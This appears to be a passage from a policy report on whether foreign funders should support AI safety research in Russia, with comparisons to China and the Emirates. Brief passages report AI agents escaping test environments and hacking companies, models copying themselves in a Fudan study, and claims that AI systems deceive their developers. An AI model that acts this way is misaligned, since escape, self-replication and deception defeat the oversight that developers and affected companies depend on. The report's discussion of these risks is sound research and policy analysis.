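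Russia left the ISTC once it no longer needed the money. President Dmitry Medvedev ordered the withdrawal in August 2010, and the Moscow office closed in July 2015, when the secretariat moved to Kazakhstan (ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement Establishing the International Science*). Schweitzer thinks the decisive factor was that nobody in the Russian government would champion the centre any longer. Some officials had begun to call it a competitor and disliked foreign programmes reaching so far into the security establishment. Russia's parliament never ratified the agreement, so the centre operated provisionally throughout its time in Moscow.

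Funding governments can also lose interest. In January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the sister centre in Ukraine, according to Euromaidan Press's *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists* (2026).

### Who the US Energy Department paid

The US Energy Department ran a parallel programme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, from 1994. It paid weapons scientists in the short term and tried to create private-sector jobs for them in the long term, usually with an American company as a partner. Payments went to personal accounts through the Moscow centre and two similar bodies. Congress barred the department from paying people who had never worked on weapons of mass destruction, and the department's own rules required at least 60% of the people on each project to have relevant experience from before 1991.

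GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (completed December 2007, released January 2008) found that the department had often failed to meet these conditions. GAO obtained complete payment records for 97 projects.

| | People | Share of people | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone paid | 6,453 | 100% | $25.1 million |
| Claimed no weapons experience | 3,472 | 54% | $10.1 million |
| Born in 1970 or later | 972 | 15% | $3.6 million |

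The last two groups overlap, so their numbers cannot be added. Of the 97 projects, 58 missed the 60% requirement. The department's review process had up to ten stages, but the department could lose track of who was on a project after approving it. One proposal named 27 people, and the project eventually paid 152.

The department objected in writing. It argued that:

- its payment agents' records for all projects showed that most participants did have weapons experience and had received most of the money;
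- asking scientists about their work on weapons did not produce reliable answers;
- no rule excluded younger scientists, and projects sometimes needed them in order to succeed and attract the older ones;
- GAO had chosen its projects by judgement, so its findings could not describe the whole programme.

GAO conceded the last point about its sample, but noted that the 97 projects covered more than 38% of the people the department said it had engaged. It also doubted that the department had enough time to check all the payment records.

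The 54% figure is probably the weakest of GAO's numbers, since it relies on what scientists declared about themselves. A weapons designer might hide that work from a foreign government, especially since three officials at American laboratories said Russian law forbade them even to ask about it. But institutes had a reason to exaggerate their staff's weapons experience, because the money depended on it. The count of younger scientists is much harder to dispute, because people born in 1970 or later were at most 21 when the Soviet Union collapsed and are very unlikely to have designed its weapons.

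Officials at 10 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes that GAO visited said the money helped them recruit and keep younger staff. Many of them worried less about scientists moving to Iran than about scientists moving to the United States and Western Europe. American money was therefore helping Russian institutes keep staff who might otherwise have emigrated to America, which Congress had not intended. Congressman John Dingell said the report raised the question of whether the programme had "perversely funded a younger generation of (Russian) weapons scientists" (Bellona (2008)). But GAO did not show that any of these younger people worked on weapons. The department maintained that only one of the institutes the auditors visited still did weapons work, while GAO replied that more than one had reported doing so.

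The programme's job figures were also doubtful. The department credited it with 2,790 private-sector jobs, of which 898 were part-time. It counted 350 at one Russian institute whose managers told GAO that no more than 160 people had worked there on the projects in question. The department said it had since confirmed the original number, but did not give GAO the evidence.

More checking might have helped, but the existing checks already delayed payments. The money passed through as many as seven offices, and scientists at 9 of the 22 institutes reported waiting between three months and a year for it. Russian researchers who lived on grants could not easily go that long without the money.

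By 2007 the Russian side had lost interest in this programme as well. A senior official of the Russian atomic energy agency told GAO that it was no longer relevant because Russia's economy was strong and its scientists posed no proliferation risk. The Energy Department had no plan for ending it but expected the programme's budget to fall from $28 million in 2007 to about $16 million in 2008. The Defense Department's separate threat-reduction partnership with Russia lasted until the invasion of Crimea in 2014, according to DTRA's *Russian Federation FactSheet* (2022).

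### Bard College in St Petersburg

A foreign partner can lose a programme in Russia even if nobody has misused money. Bard College, a small liberal arts college in New York State, began working with St Petersburg State University in 1997. Students could earn degrees from both institutions, and in 2011 the partnership became a separate faculty with Aleksei Kudrin, a former finance minister thought to be close to Putin, as its dean. Up to 45 students a year went each way, according to RFE/RL's *'An Attack On Young People'*.

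The arrangement depended on the state at almost every point. The university was a state institution, its rector decided how to deal with prosecutors, and the government could reorganise the faculty. In early 2021 the government decided to turn the faculty into an independent university. About a month after the decision became official, Bard announced a $500 million endowment from Soros, whose Open Society organisations Russia had banned in 2015. The rector then invited prosecutors to check whether the university was complying with the law, and a pro-Kremlin council of non-profit organisations complained that Soros was using the faculty to indoctrinate young people. On 21 June prosecutors moved to ban Bard as an undesirable organisation.

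The timing suggests that the Soros gift contributed to the ban, although one instructor, Ilya Utekhin, linked the ban to that September's parliamentary elections. If the gift did contribute, Bard lost its Russian programme partly because of money it received in New York. A foundation that funds a team in Moscow could cause similar trouble for that team by making a grant or accepting a donation elsewhere.

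Maksim Olenichev, a lawyer in St Petersburg, explained that the faculty had to stop all joint projects immediately, return any unspent money from Bard and stop distributing literature that Bard had helped to produce. Unlike MIT, which could decide when to leave Skoltech, Bard's staff and students had no choice about when to end the partnership. Utekhin, who had spent four months at Bard, pointed out that people who want to stay out of trouble can avoid protests but cannot change where they once studied.

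The partnership ended despite Kudrin's position and its 24-year history. It had educated many students by then, so the effort was not a complete failure. But a research project that stops halfway may leave much less behind than a teaching program whose students have already graduated.

### What depended on Russian consent

Paying scientists directly was probably the most successful safeguard in these programmes. It kept institute directors from taking most of the money, and in Soros's case it measurably increased research. But even this required the state's help. Dezhina and Graham report that the Russian government exempted Soros's foundation from tax and later kept a list of other foreign organisations whose grants were exempt. A foundation that pays researchers in Moscow today cannot count on an exemption, and it also has to contend with sanctions and the risk that the justice ministry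 will label the recipients foreign agents.

Audits and site visits depended even more on consent. Project agreements gave the Moscow centre's staff the right to enter laboratories, but only with 20 to 35 days' notice, long enough for an institute to tidy its records. The Russian government also had to approve every proposal. Four biological institutes under the defence ministry never submitted any, so the auditors had no access to some of the scientists who most worried US officials. Officials at the centre said Russia refused to provide scientists' résumés.

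A private foundation would be in a weaker position than the centre, which was backed by a treaty. The foundation could write inspections into its contract, but its auditors would still need visas and the institute's permission. The FSB would also be likely to question an institute that let Americans interview its staff confidentially.

Ganguli's method needed much less cooperation, since anyone abroad can look up publications in a database and nobody in Moscow can prevent it. Counting papers can show whether a grant produced open research, but it would not reveal that a researcher had spent half the year working on a drone.

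Russia was also unusually short of money when the programmes ran. Ganguli notes that studies in rich countries usually find small effects from research grants, because a scientist who loses one grant can often get another. In 1993 a Russian scientist without Soros's $500 might have had no salary at all. Three interpretability researchers in Moscow today could probably find decent jobs at Sber or Yandex, so a grant would change their plans less. Their institute also has more of its own money to withdraw, so the worse rows of the table are more plausible now than they would have been in 1993.

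Political protection for foundations has also weakened. In the 1990s nationalists and the security agencies already accused foreign foundations of spying, but Dezhina and Graham wrote in 2002 that the highest authorities had rejected all such attacks. Putin later made a similar complaint himself, and the Dynasty Foundation closed even though its money came from a Russian.

Foreign funders no longer have the influence that Russia's poverty once gave them. Russian officials let inspectors into secret institutes partly because the institutes could not pay their staff. By September 2006, the deputy head of the atomic energy agency was saying that Russia found it easier and more convenient to pay for its own nuclear security projects. A university AI centre with a large state grant could likewise find it easier to pay for its own safety research than to accept $200,000 from abroad, and its director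 would lose very little by turning the auditors away.

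## China and the United Arab Emirates as comparisons

China's government directs AI research at least as firmly as Russia's, and its law on foreign charities is stricter in some respects. Yet Chinese scientists regularly publish AI safety research and meet foreign colleagues, sometimes with American philanthropic money, so state direction alone can't explain why so little foreign-funded safety work exists in Russia. The war, the sanctions and the small size of the Russian field probably explain more. Funders face a different problem in the United Arab Emirates, where the government spends so much on AI that a foreign grant hardly matters.

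### Party and state in Chinese AI

In 2017 China's government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's two dozen or so most senior officials, held a study session on AI. The session's themes included industrial applications, self-reliance and "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. Xi Jinping gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, which DigiChina's *Forum* treats as a sign of how much AI now matters to the government.

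The Chinese Communist Party can steer universities without a special AI law. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, point out that university presidents are generally party officials, so research priorities tend to match national ones. The state's control over companies varies more. When the AI developer DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in 2026, 30 billion came from large institutional investors, including the Chinese government, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept full voting control.

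*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Chinese developers are also short of computing power. Officials who allocate computers can therefore influence research in China much as they can in Russia, although China makes its own AI chips.

The Mandarin word *anquan* means both safety and security, as *bezopasnost* does in Russian. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require developers to assess the *anquan* of their services, and Singer and colleagues say these assessments are mainly about politically sensitive content. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square would therefore do well on them. The final rules were looser than the draft because the government wanted economic growth, much as Russian officials later weakened their own bill. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the party's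 political goals seriously constrain Chinese scientists, and that parts of the state's idea of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

Unlike most Russian officials, Chinese leaders also talk about losing control of AI. The official summary of the Politburo session warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and proposed systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar statements, including one about ensuring humanity can "press the stop button at critical moments". Putin has also spoken of somebody pressing a button, but he was referring to foreigners switching off Russian technology.

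The Chinese state has a real but limited interest in this risk. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises a report in which a large state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that very advanced AI could escape control, but made this a medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely in the near term. *AI Safety in China #21* reports that China's first national standards on AI security also concentrate on current harms. Still, a laboratory in Shanghai can cite its government's statements to support a proposal to study deceptive models, which would be harder in Moscow.

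### The 2017 law on foreign non-profits

A foreign foundation that wants to pay for such a study has to deal with the Chinese police. China's law on overseas non-governmental organisations took effect on 1 January 2017 and covers foreign foundations, think tanks and other non-profits. The Beijing Municipal Public Security Bureau's English text, *Law of the People’s Republic of China on Administration of Activities* (2018), gives them two ways to operate.

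- **An office.** The organisation must have been active abroad for more than two years. It needs an official sponsor, and then applies to the police, who have 60 days to decide. Every year it submits a plan and an audited report to both.
- **A temporary activity.** The organisation needs no office, but it needs a Chinese partner, which files the agreement, budget and source of funds with the police at least 15 days in advance. The activity can last a year, after which the partner has to file again.

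ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, describes the first arrangement as "dual management", because both the sponsor and the police supervise the office.

The law allows only four kinds of partner for temporary activities: state organs, people's organisations (mostly bodies led by the party), public institutions and social organisations. State universities count as public institutions, but companies do not qualify. The law therefore pushes foreign money towards state-linked institutions, where the funder has less control. Even a foundation that preferred an independent start-up would find a state laboratory much easier to fund.

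Suppose the three interpretability researchers worked in Beijing instead of Moscow. The foundation could not simply pay them as individuals, because Chinese law forbids an organisation that has neither registered nor filed from financing "any organization or individual" to carry out activities on its behalf. Researchers who knowingly took the money would break the law too. The police can confiscate it and, in serious cases, detain those directly responsible for up to ten days. A lawyer might argue that independent research is not an activity on the foundation's behalf, but the researchers would bear the risk if that argument failed.

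If the foundation filed a temporary activity, it would have to send the $200,000 through its partner's bank account, so it could not pay scientists directly, which was the safeguard that worked best in Russia in the 1990s.

The law also lets police detain people for up to 15 days if a foreign organisation funds political activities, illegally obtains state secrets or spreads "harmful information" that damages national interests. The authorities can also put the organisation on an unwelcome list and permanently bar it from working in China. Russia's law on undesirable organisations is harsher, but comparing only these two laws understates the penalties in China, where the laws on espionage and state secrets carry far heavier sentences. China widened its definition of espionage in 2023.

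Universities have an easier route. ChinaFile's *What is the Foreign NGO Law* explains that foreign schools and academic organisations that cooperate with Chinese counterparts fall outside the law, though other state rules on exchanges still apply. A foundation could fund Oxford for a joint project with Tsinghua University in Beijing. Oxford would then choose its partners and check the spending, which would put one more intermediary between the foundation and the research.

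### Who pays for Chinese safety work

Much of the English-language information about Chinese AI safety comes from Concordia AI, which SCAI's profile *Brian Tse* (2025) describes as a Beijing-based social enterprise. Its founder, Tse, is a former investment banker. It also manages contacts with the United Nations and unofficial dialogues between experts, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile *Kwan Yee Ng*. Neither profile names Concordia AI's funders, so a foreign partner worried about influence would have to ask the organisation.

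In November 2025 Concordia AI began to publish risk scores for leading models, at first covering 50 models from 15 developers in China, the United States and Europe. The scores cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to the summaries in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. By August, after a revision of the platform, its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Changes to the tests could explain part of the rise. Even so, an organisation in Beijing published bad news about the industry within weeks of Xi's speech.

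**Shanghai AI Laboratory** relies on the state, mainly through Shanghai's city government. Its director chairs a state standards group on AI safety whose vice-chair is a police research institute, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework that sorts risks into three zones. A developer can release a model in the green zone with routine monitoring, needs stronger safeguards in the yellow zone, and should stop development or release in the red zone.

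The laboratory then applied the framework to recent Chinese and American models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It put no model in the red zone. It rated most models yellow for persuasion and manipulation, could not rule out yellow for most on biological and chemical risks, and rated all of them green for cyberattacks. These findings are more than a year old and are weak evidence about current models, but a safety team in London would ask the same questions. In the same month the laboratory released SafeWork-R1, a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. It scored on average about 47% higher than the original Qwen model on safety tests, though that figure depends partly on which tests the laboratory chose.

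Chinese researchers can criticise Chinese models by name, at least on technical matters. In December 2024 Pan Xudong and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that a Qwen model copied itself onto the same computer in 90% of trials, compared with 50% for a model from the American company Meta. They had given the models the necessary tools and access, so the test measured whether the models could copy themselves, not whether they would try to escape. Official testers are less open about which companies' models they criticise. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated institute, found high risks in its 2025 tests but published most results without company names, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. This makes it hard for users to tell which models to avoid.

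The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Singer and colleagues found no sign in mid-2025 that it had a budget or staff of its own, while the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. CnAISDA's telephone number and address belonged to Tsinghua. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, wrote that the government supported its creation, but it is unclear which part of the government did.

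CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad. Its website was only in English, and its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order. At its launch in Paris, it distributed six proposals, including early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. In July 2025 it held the World AI Conference's first plenary session on safety, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned about chemical, biological and nuclear misuse (Concordia AI's *Special Edition*). It is not known for experiments, and a foreign foundation has little to fund there except meetings.

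One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, could also cause trouble for a partner. It belongs to the industry ministry and has little history in AI safety, but it offers testing services to the military industry and helps turn civilian inventions into military products and military inventions into civilian ones. A funder that checked only Tsinghua would miss these military ties.

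The clearest example of Western money in this field is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of senior scientists organised by the Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* lists two grants to the forum totalling $1,167,513. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists another $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, bringing the total to about $1.6 million, eight times the hypothetical Moscow grant.

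In July 2025 the forum held the fourth dialogue in Shanghai with Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉* (Gu, 2025) reports that the participants called on governments and researchers to keep advanced AI aligned and under human control, and cited evidence that existing systems deceive their developers. More than 20 experts signed the statement. They asked for safety tests before release, some run by outsiders, and for a permanent global oversight body, according to an article on the Chinese portal NetEase. Such rules would also apply to Chinese companies, so the statement did not serve only the hosts' interests.

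The hosts did benefit. The day before the signing, Shanghai's party secretary received Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and best-known signatory, and other experts attending the World AI Conference. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) reports that the visitors praised the city's progress. Makedonsky objected to his own presence at Skoltech for a similar reason, because he thought it made the Russian government look better. In Shanghai, though, the scientists also got a public statement on a risk that the state ranked fairly low.

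### The Beijing Academy of AI

Taking part in safety work does not protect an institution from American restrictions. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) opened in 2018 with support from the science ministry and the city government. In March 2024 it hosted the second IDAIS meeting, and at its annual conference that June several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese safety institute. It also worked with Singapore on red-teaming, deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

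On 25 March 2025 the US Commerce Department added BAAI to its Entity List, which means exporters need a licence to send it controlled goods and technology. BAAI was one of 80 additions, some of them from the Emirates, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). American officials accused BAAI and 11 others of developing advanced AI, supercomputers and chips for Chinese users close to the "military-industrial complex", according to the Inquirer's *US slaps trade restrictions on dozens of entities with eye on China*.

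BAAI protested that it was a "private non-profit scientific research institution" (ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*). *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025) reports that BAAI also said its research was public and that it had joined international dialogues on AI safety. Singer and colleagues call it government-backed. Both descriptions can be true, because a legally private body can depend on state money, as AIRI in Moscow does indirectly.

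The United States accused BAAI in its notice without publishing the evidence, and BAAI did not address who used its work in its reply, so the matter remains unsettled. A laboratory can host a sincere discussion of AI risk while also helping a military supplier.

The listing is much milder than the blocking sanctions on Skoltech, because it restricts goods, software and technology but not money. An American foundation could in principle pay a BAAI researcher's stipend, subject to Chinese law, but could not send controlled processors without a licence. Anyone can read BAAI's published papers. Banks and university lawyers may still refuse to deal with BAAI, as they do with many lawful Russian payments.

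A funder should expect such a listing to last because, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the committee in charge can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Its members come from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and sometimes the Treasury. The safety partners on the Entity List include Zhipu as well as BAAI. Zhipu was the first Chinese company to sign the international safety commitments that AI developers made in Seoul in May 2024, and the US added it to the list in January 2025.

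### Criticism of joint research, and the replies

American politicians have increasingly attacked research with Chinese institutions. In September 2024 Republicans on two House committees reported that the Defense Department had helped fund more than 8,000 papers with Chinese co-authors, including over 2,000 with co-authors at institutions tied to China's defence industry. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed a ban on American AI research and development with China. Later that year John Moolenaar, who chaired the House committee on China, backed a measure to deny federal research money to scientists who worked with institutions connected to hostile states.

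Two Stanford physicists organised a letter against Moolenaar's measure, and hundreds of American academics signed it. They argued that such a broad ban would damage American science. Congress left the measure out of the final defence bill in December 2025. If it had passed, an American safety researcher who wrote a paper with a colleague at a Chinese state laboratory could have lost federal funding, whatever the paper was about.

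The Human Rights Foundation, a campaign group, made the most detailed recent case against two Chinese state laboratories, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (a different body from Shanghai AI Laboratory). *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) presents a study of the two, which had written about 3,000 papers with researchers abroad since 2020. The Shanghai institute's director came from the company that built a policing system for Xinjiang, where China has detained Uyghurs and other Muslims on a large scale.

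The headline overstates the connection to American public money. The press release counts 17 cases in which the Shanghai institute's papers acknowledged US science, health or navy funding. Some of its examples are also weak. It describes a program called AlphaTracker as able to continuously monitor individuals in crowds, but AlphaTracker appears to be a tool neuroscientists made to track laboratory mice on video. Somebody could adapt it to people, though better software for that purpose already exists.

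Its British example is more troubling. A $13 million programme at the University of Bath formally listed Zhejiang Lab as a partner and, according to the foundation, worked on recognising people by their walk. Chinese police could use this to identify people whose faces they cannot see. The foundation also identifies a real gap in funders' checks, because Chinese laboratories seldom receive the grants themselves but gain knowledge through co-authors who do. The foundation that paid Oxford for joint work with Tsinghua would face this problem.

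None of these examples concerns AI safety. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) argues that how much a joint project gives away depends on its subject. A critic could fairly reply that a state laboratory gains contacts and prestige even from a harmless project, and may use them in another project.

### Travel

The Chinese government also limits contact from its side. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they would reveal secrets or that the Americans would detain them. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials afterwards. The Information, a technology news site, reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports.

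These limits evidently do not apply to everyone. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports that Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua, attended the fifth IDAIS meeting at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the participants warned that within a year people with minimal technical skill would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and has received a public letter of praise from Xi, so his experience may be very different from that of a young engineer at DeepSeek.

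Third countries make meetings easier. Singapore held a scientific exchange on AI safety in May 2026, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists people from Fudan, Zhejiang University and Huawei alongside a member of Japan's AI safety institute. Huawei's researcher was able to take part even though the company has been on the Entity List since 2019. A funder who wants Chinese and American scientists to work together would probably do better to pay for a week in Singapore than for a visit to California.

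### The Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has about ten million residents, most of them foreigners, and its rulers have decided to fund its entry into AI. In 2017 the country appointed a minister for artificial intelligence. Abu Dhabi, the richest of the seven emirates, opened the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and gives its graduate students free tuition and a stipend. The emirate's Technology Innovation Institute develops the Falcon models, and G42, a company whose chairman is also the national security adviser, builds data centres. All three institutions are linked to the state, and the ruling family can choose who runs them.

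A foreign safety grant would be tiny compared with the UAE's own spending on AI. The Technology Innovation Institute used about seven million processor-hours to train Falcon 180B in 2023. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the computing alone would have cost about $14 million, seventy times the Moscow grant. In 2024 Abu Dhabi announced a $300 million foundation to support open Falcon models, roughly eight times the total support for the British-led Alignment Project.

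If a foreign foundation offered MBZUAI $200,000 for interpretability research, the university could accept the grant and drop the topic a year later, because losing the money would not noticeably affect its budget. The grant would also be almost entirely fungible, since the university could have paid for the same research itself. The money might still matter to a professor who wanted to hire an assistant for an unfashionable project.

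Money more often flows from the UAE to American AI companies than the other way. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, bought a stake in OpenAI in 2024. In July 2025 Wired published a leaked memo in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told employees that the company would seek investment from the Gulf even though this would probably enrich "dictators". Safety-minded employees of AI companies in California may therefore have more reason to worry about Emirati influence on their employers than to hope to influence Abu Dhabi.

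Emirati institutions do some safety work without foreign encouragement. Besides the Kazakh and Russian test *Qorǵau*, researchers at MBZUAI have written an Arabic safety test of 5,799 questions (Ashraf, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They judged each answer on controversial subjects twice, once from a government's point of view and once from the opposition's. This method makes a test's political assumptions visible, and notably, it came from a university in an authoritarian state. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute also signed the Seoul safety commitments, and G42 published a safety framework in February 2025.

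Outsiders can check some of this work because the university releases many of its models. In September 2025, for example, MBZUAI and G42 presented a reasoning model called K2 Think, and researchers at ETH Zurich soon argued that its results were inflated, partly because some test problems also appeared in the training data.

Political research is much more dangerous. Matthew Hedges, a doctoral student at Durham University, went to the Emirates in 2018 to study the country's security policy. A court sentenced him to life in prison for spying, and the president pardoned him within a week, after British protests. Nasser bin Ghaith, an Emirati economist who had taught at the Abu Dhabi branch of the Sorbonne, received ten years in 2017, largely for critical posts on Twitter. An interpretability researcher has little in common with either man, but someone who studied how G42's technology helps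 the state watch its residents might have more. A foreign researcher whose visa depends on their employer could also lose both the job and the visa without a trial.

Those who supply the chips have the real influence over Emirati AI. Since October 2023 Nvidia has needed an American licence to sell its most advanced processors in the Emirates. G42 promised to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company and took a seat on its board, under security terms that both governments backed. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports to G42 equivalent to as many as 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. Washington used this influence to keep technology from reaching China. It could in principle also require safety tests for a licence, although American companies would lose sales if the Emirates refused.

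### What a foreign partner can offer

Money gives foreign funders little influence in Beijing or Abu Dhabi today, but recognition has worked better in China. Singer and colleagues trace CnAISDA partly to Britain's decision, controversial at the time, to invite China to its 2023 AI summit, where Chinese scientists saw other countries set up safety institutes. They think the government backed CnAISDA mostly because it wanted to take part in discussions like those at the summit. The invitation therefore helped well-connected Chinese scientists get something they already wanted.

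This kind of influence is weak, since a government can attend meetings and ignore their conclusions. By mid-2025 CnAISDA had not led to any compulsory tests of Chinese models. But 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had signed a domestic version of the Seoul commitments under an industry alliance that the industry ministry guides. Foreign scientists had helped spread the idea without paying for any of it.

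Russia has fewer senior scientists who could use an invitation this way, and many Western institutions would not send one during the war. The ratings in the table are judgements, and they are least certain for the Emirates, where few foreign funders have tried to support safety research.

| | Russia | China | Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal risk to researchers | High for military topics or contact with banned organisations, otherwise lower but hard to predict | Moderate: detention for unfiled money from foreign charities, long sentences for secrets, easier terms for university exchanges | Low for technical work, severe for criticism of the state |
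| Sanctions | Blocking of major institutions and banks, bans on chip exports | Mainly export controls, with BAAI and Zhipu on the Entity List | No broad sanctions, but licences for advanced chips and some listed companies |
| State demand for safety work | Weak, and mostly for information security and approved content | Moderate, including loss of control, but behind growth and political control | Modest, mainly for Arabic-language safety and international reputation |
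| Ability to publish | Fair for technical results, poor for political ones | Good for technical results, even critical ones, but poor for political ones | Good for technical results, poor for criticism of the Emirates |
| Funder leverage | Low, since the state can replace a small grant and sanctions block larger ones | Low through money, some through invitations and joint work | Very low through money, high for chip suppliers and the US government |

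## When outside funding is defensible and on what terms

A foreign grant for AI safety work in Moscow is easiest to defend when the researchers study openly available models, need nothing from a state-linked institution and have seriously considered doing the work abroad. Few proposals would meet all three conditions, so a funder can accept the general case for safety research across borders and still reject most proposals from Moscow.

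### The argument for funding

Supporters of a grant for AI safety work in Russia need to show that accidents with powerful AI would affect other countries, that researchers in Russia have access to people and models that outsiders do not, and that the work would not happen without foreign money.

The claim about accidents has the best support. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that in 2026 AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and hacked four companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts open models. The European Union may open formal investigations, although Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether its AI law covers models that escape during testing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the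 Triple Risk of an AI Race*, go much further, arguing that humans could lose control of far more capable systems altogether, which would endanger people everywhere, whoever had built them.

But both companies are American, and Russia cannot build models as powerful as theirs. Preventing an accident in California requires better methods there, which could come from Toronto as easily as from Moscow. Russian developers are more likely to cause harm with the open models they adapt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that such models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and warns that their risks spread internationally and irreversibly after release. A Russian company that retrained Qwen carelessly could therefore cause harm abroad. Safety research would prevent this only if the company used it, and there is no evidence that Sber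 or Yandex would take advice from a foreign-funded team.

Researchers in Moscow have some advantages over outsiders. They may know engineers at Sber and Yandex, and they can argue with them in Russian. Rivals also seem to accept each other's safety ideas sometimes. Bucknall and colleagues describe how the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation, with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Both countries benefited if the other's weapons could not go off by accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

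The people with the most access to a model have the least freedom to use it. An engineer who can inspect an unreleased version of GigaChat works for Sber, which decides what outsiders may learn. A researcher without ties to Sber can download the released weights or query the service, but so can researchers abroad. Many native speakers also live abroad. *Transformation of Science and Education in Russia under Sanctions 2022–2026* (Orlova, 2026) gives preliminary estimates that 6,000 to 10,000 scientists have left since the invasion. Personal influence is harder to replace from abroad and may be the best reason to support someone in Moscow, though it justifies courses and conversations better than a two-year study of Qwen.

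Some evidence suggests that safety researchers in Russia would struggle to find other funding. A year into the full-scale war, a Russian mathematician said in *One year after Ukraine's invasion*, an article in Utrecht University's news site DUB, that "Unless you work for the military, you have little chance of a grant." This is one person's account, and Skoltech's state grant for applied AI is an exception. But alignment scored low on commercial promise in the national research programme, so three people who want to study deception in language models may well have no Russian funder.

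They would also be cheap. The hypothetical $200,000 grant would pay for the processors and six person-years of work in Moscow. The Long-Term Future Fund once paid $50,000 for six months of one person's interpretability research, and at that rate $200,000 would pay for two person-years.

A funder should, however, compare the Moscow team with the best other use of the $200,000. If an equally good team in Warsaw would answer the same question six months later, the grant gets the answer six months sooner. The case for funding is much stronger when an unusually able researcher cannot leave Russia and works on a problem that others have neglected. There may be a few such people, but a foundation would need to know the field and the person well to recognise one.

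### The argument for refusal

Opponents of funding say that it strengthens the Russian state, endangers researchers and makes their institutions look respectable.

Orlova, who heads the science news outlet T-invariant, argues that the Kremlin now uses science and education to keep the regime in power, and that universities have become resources for the war economy. On this view, any grant helps the regime, if only through taxes. One participant in *Weighing reputational and moral consequences of leaving* claimed that at least 35% of a Moscow engineer's taxes pay for the war. At an income tax rate of 13%, the grant's $140,000 in stipends would yield $18,200 in tax, of which about $6,400 would go to the war if the claim is right. That amount would make no difference to the army, but a donor could reasonably object to paying it.

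The best reply is Orlova's own conclusion that Russia's natural sciences and technology were not weakened when Western governments and universities cut off nearly all institutional cooperation after the invasion. Skoltech received 22 termination notices from Western partners in 2022, and by 2026 it had made more than 15 agreements with Chinese universities and research centres. China now accounts for 22% of Russia's joint publications, more than any other country. If losing so many Western partners did so little damage, $200,000 from one foundation can hardly help the state much.

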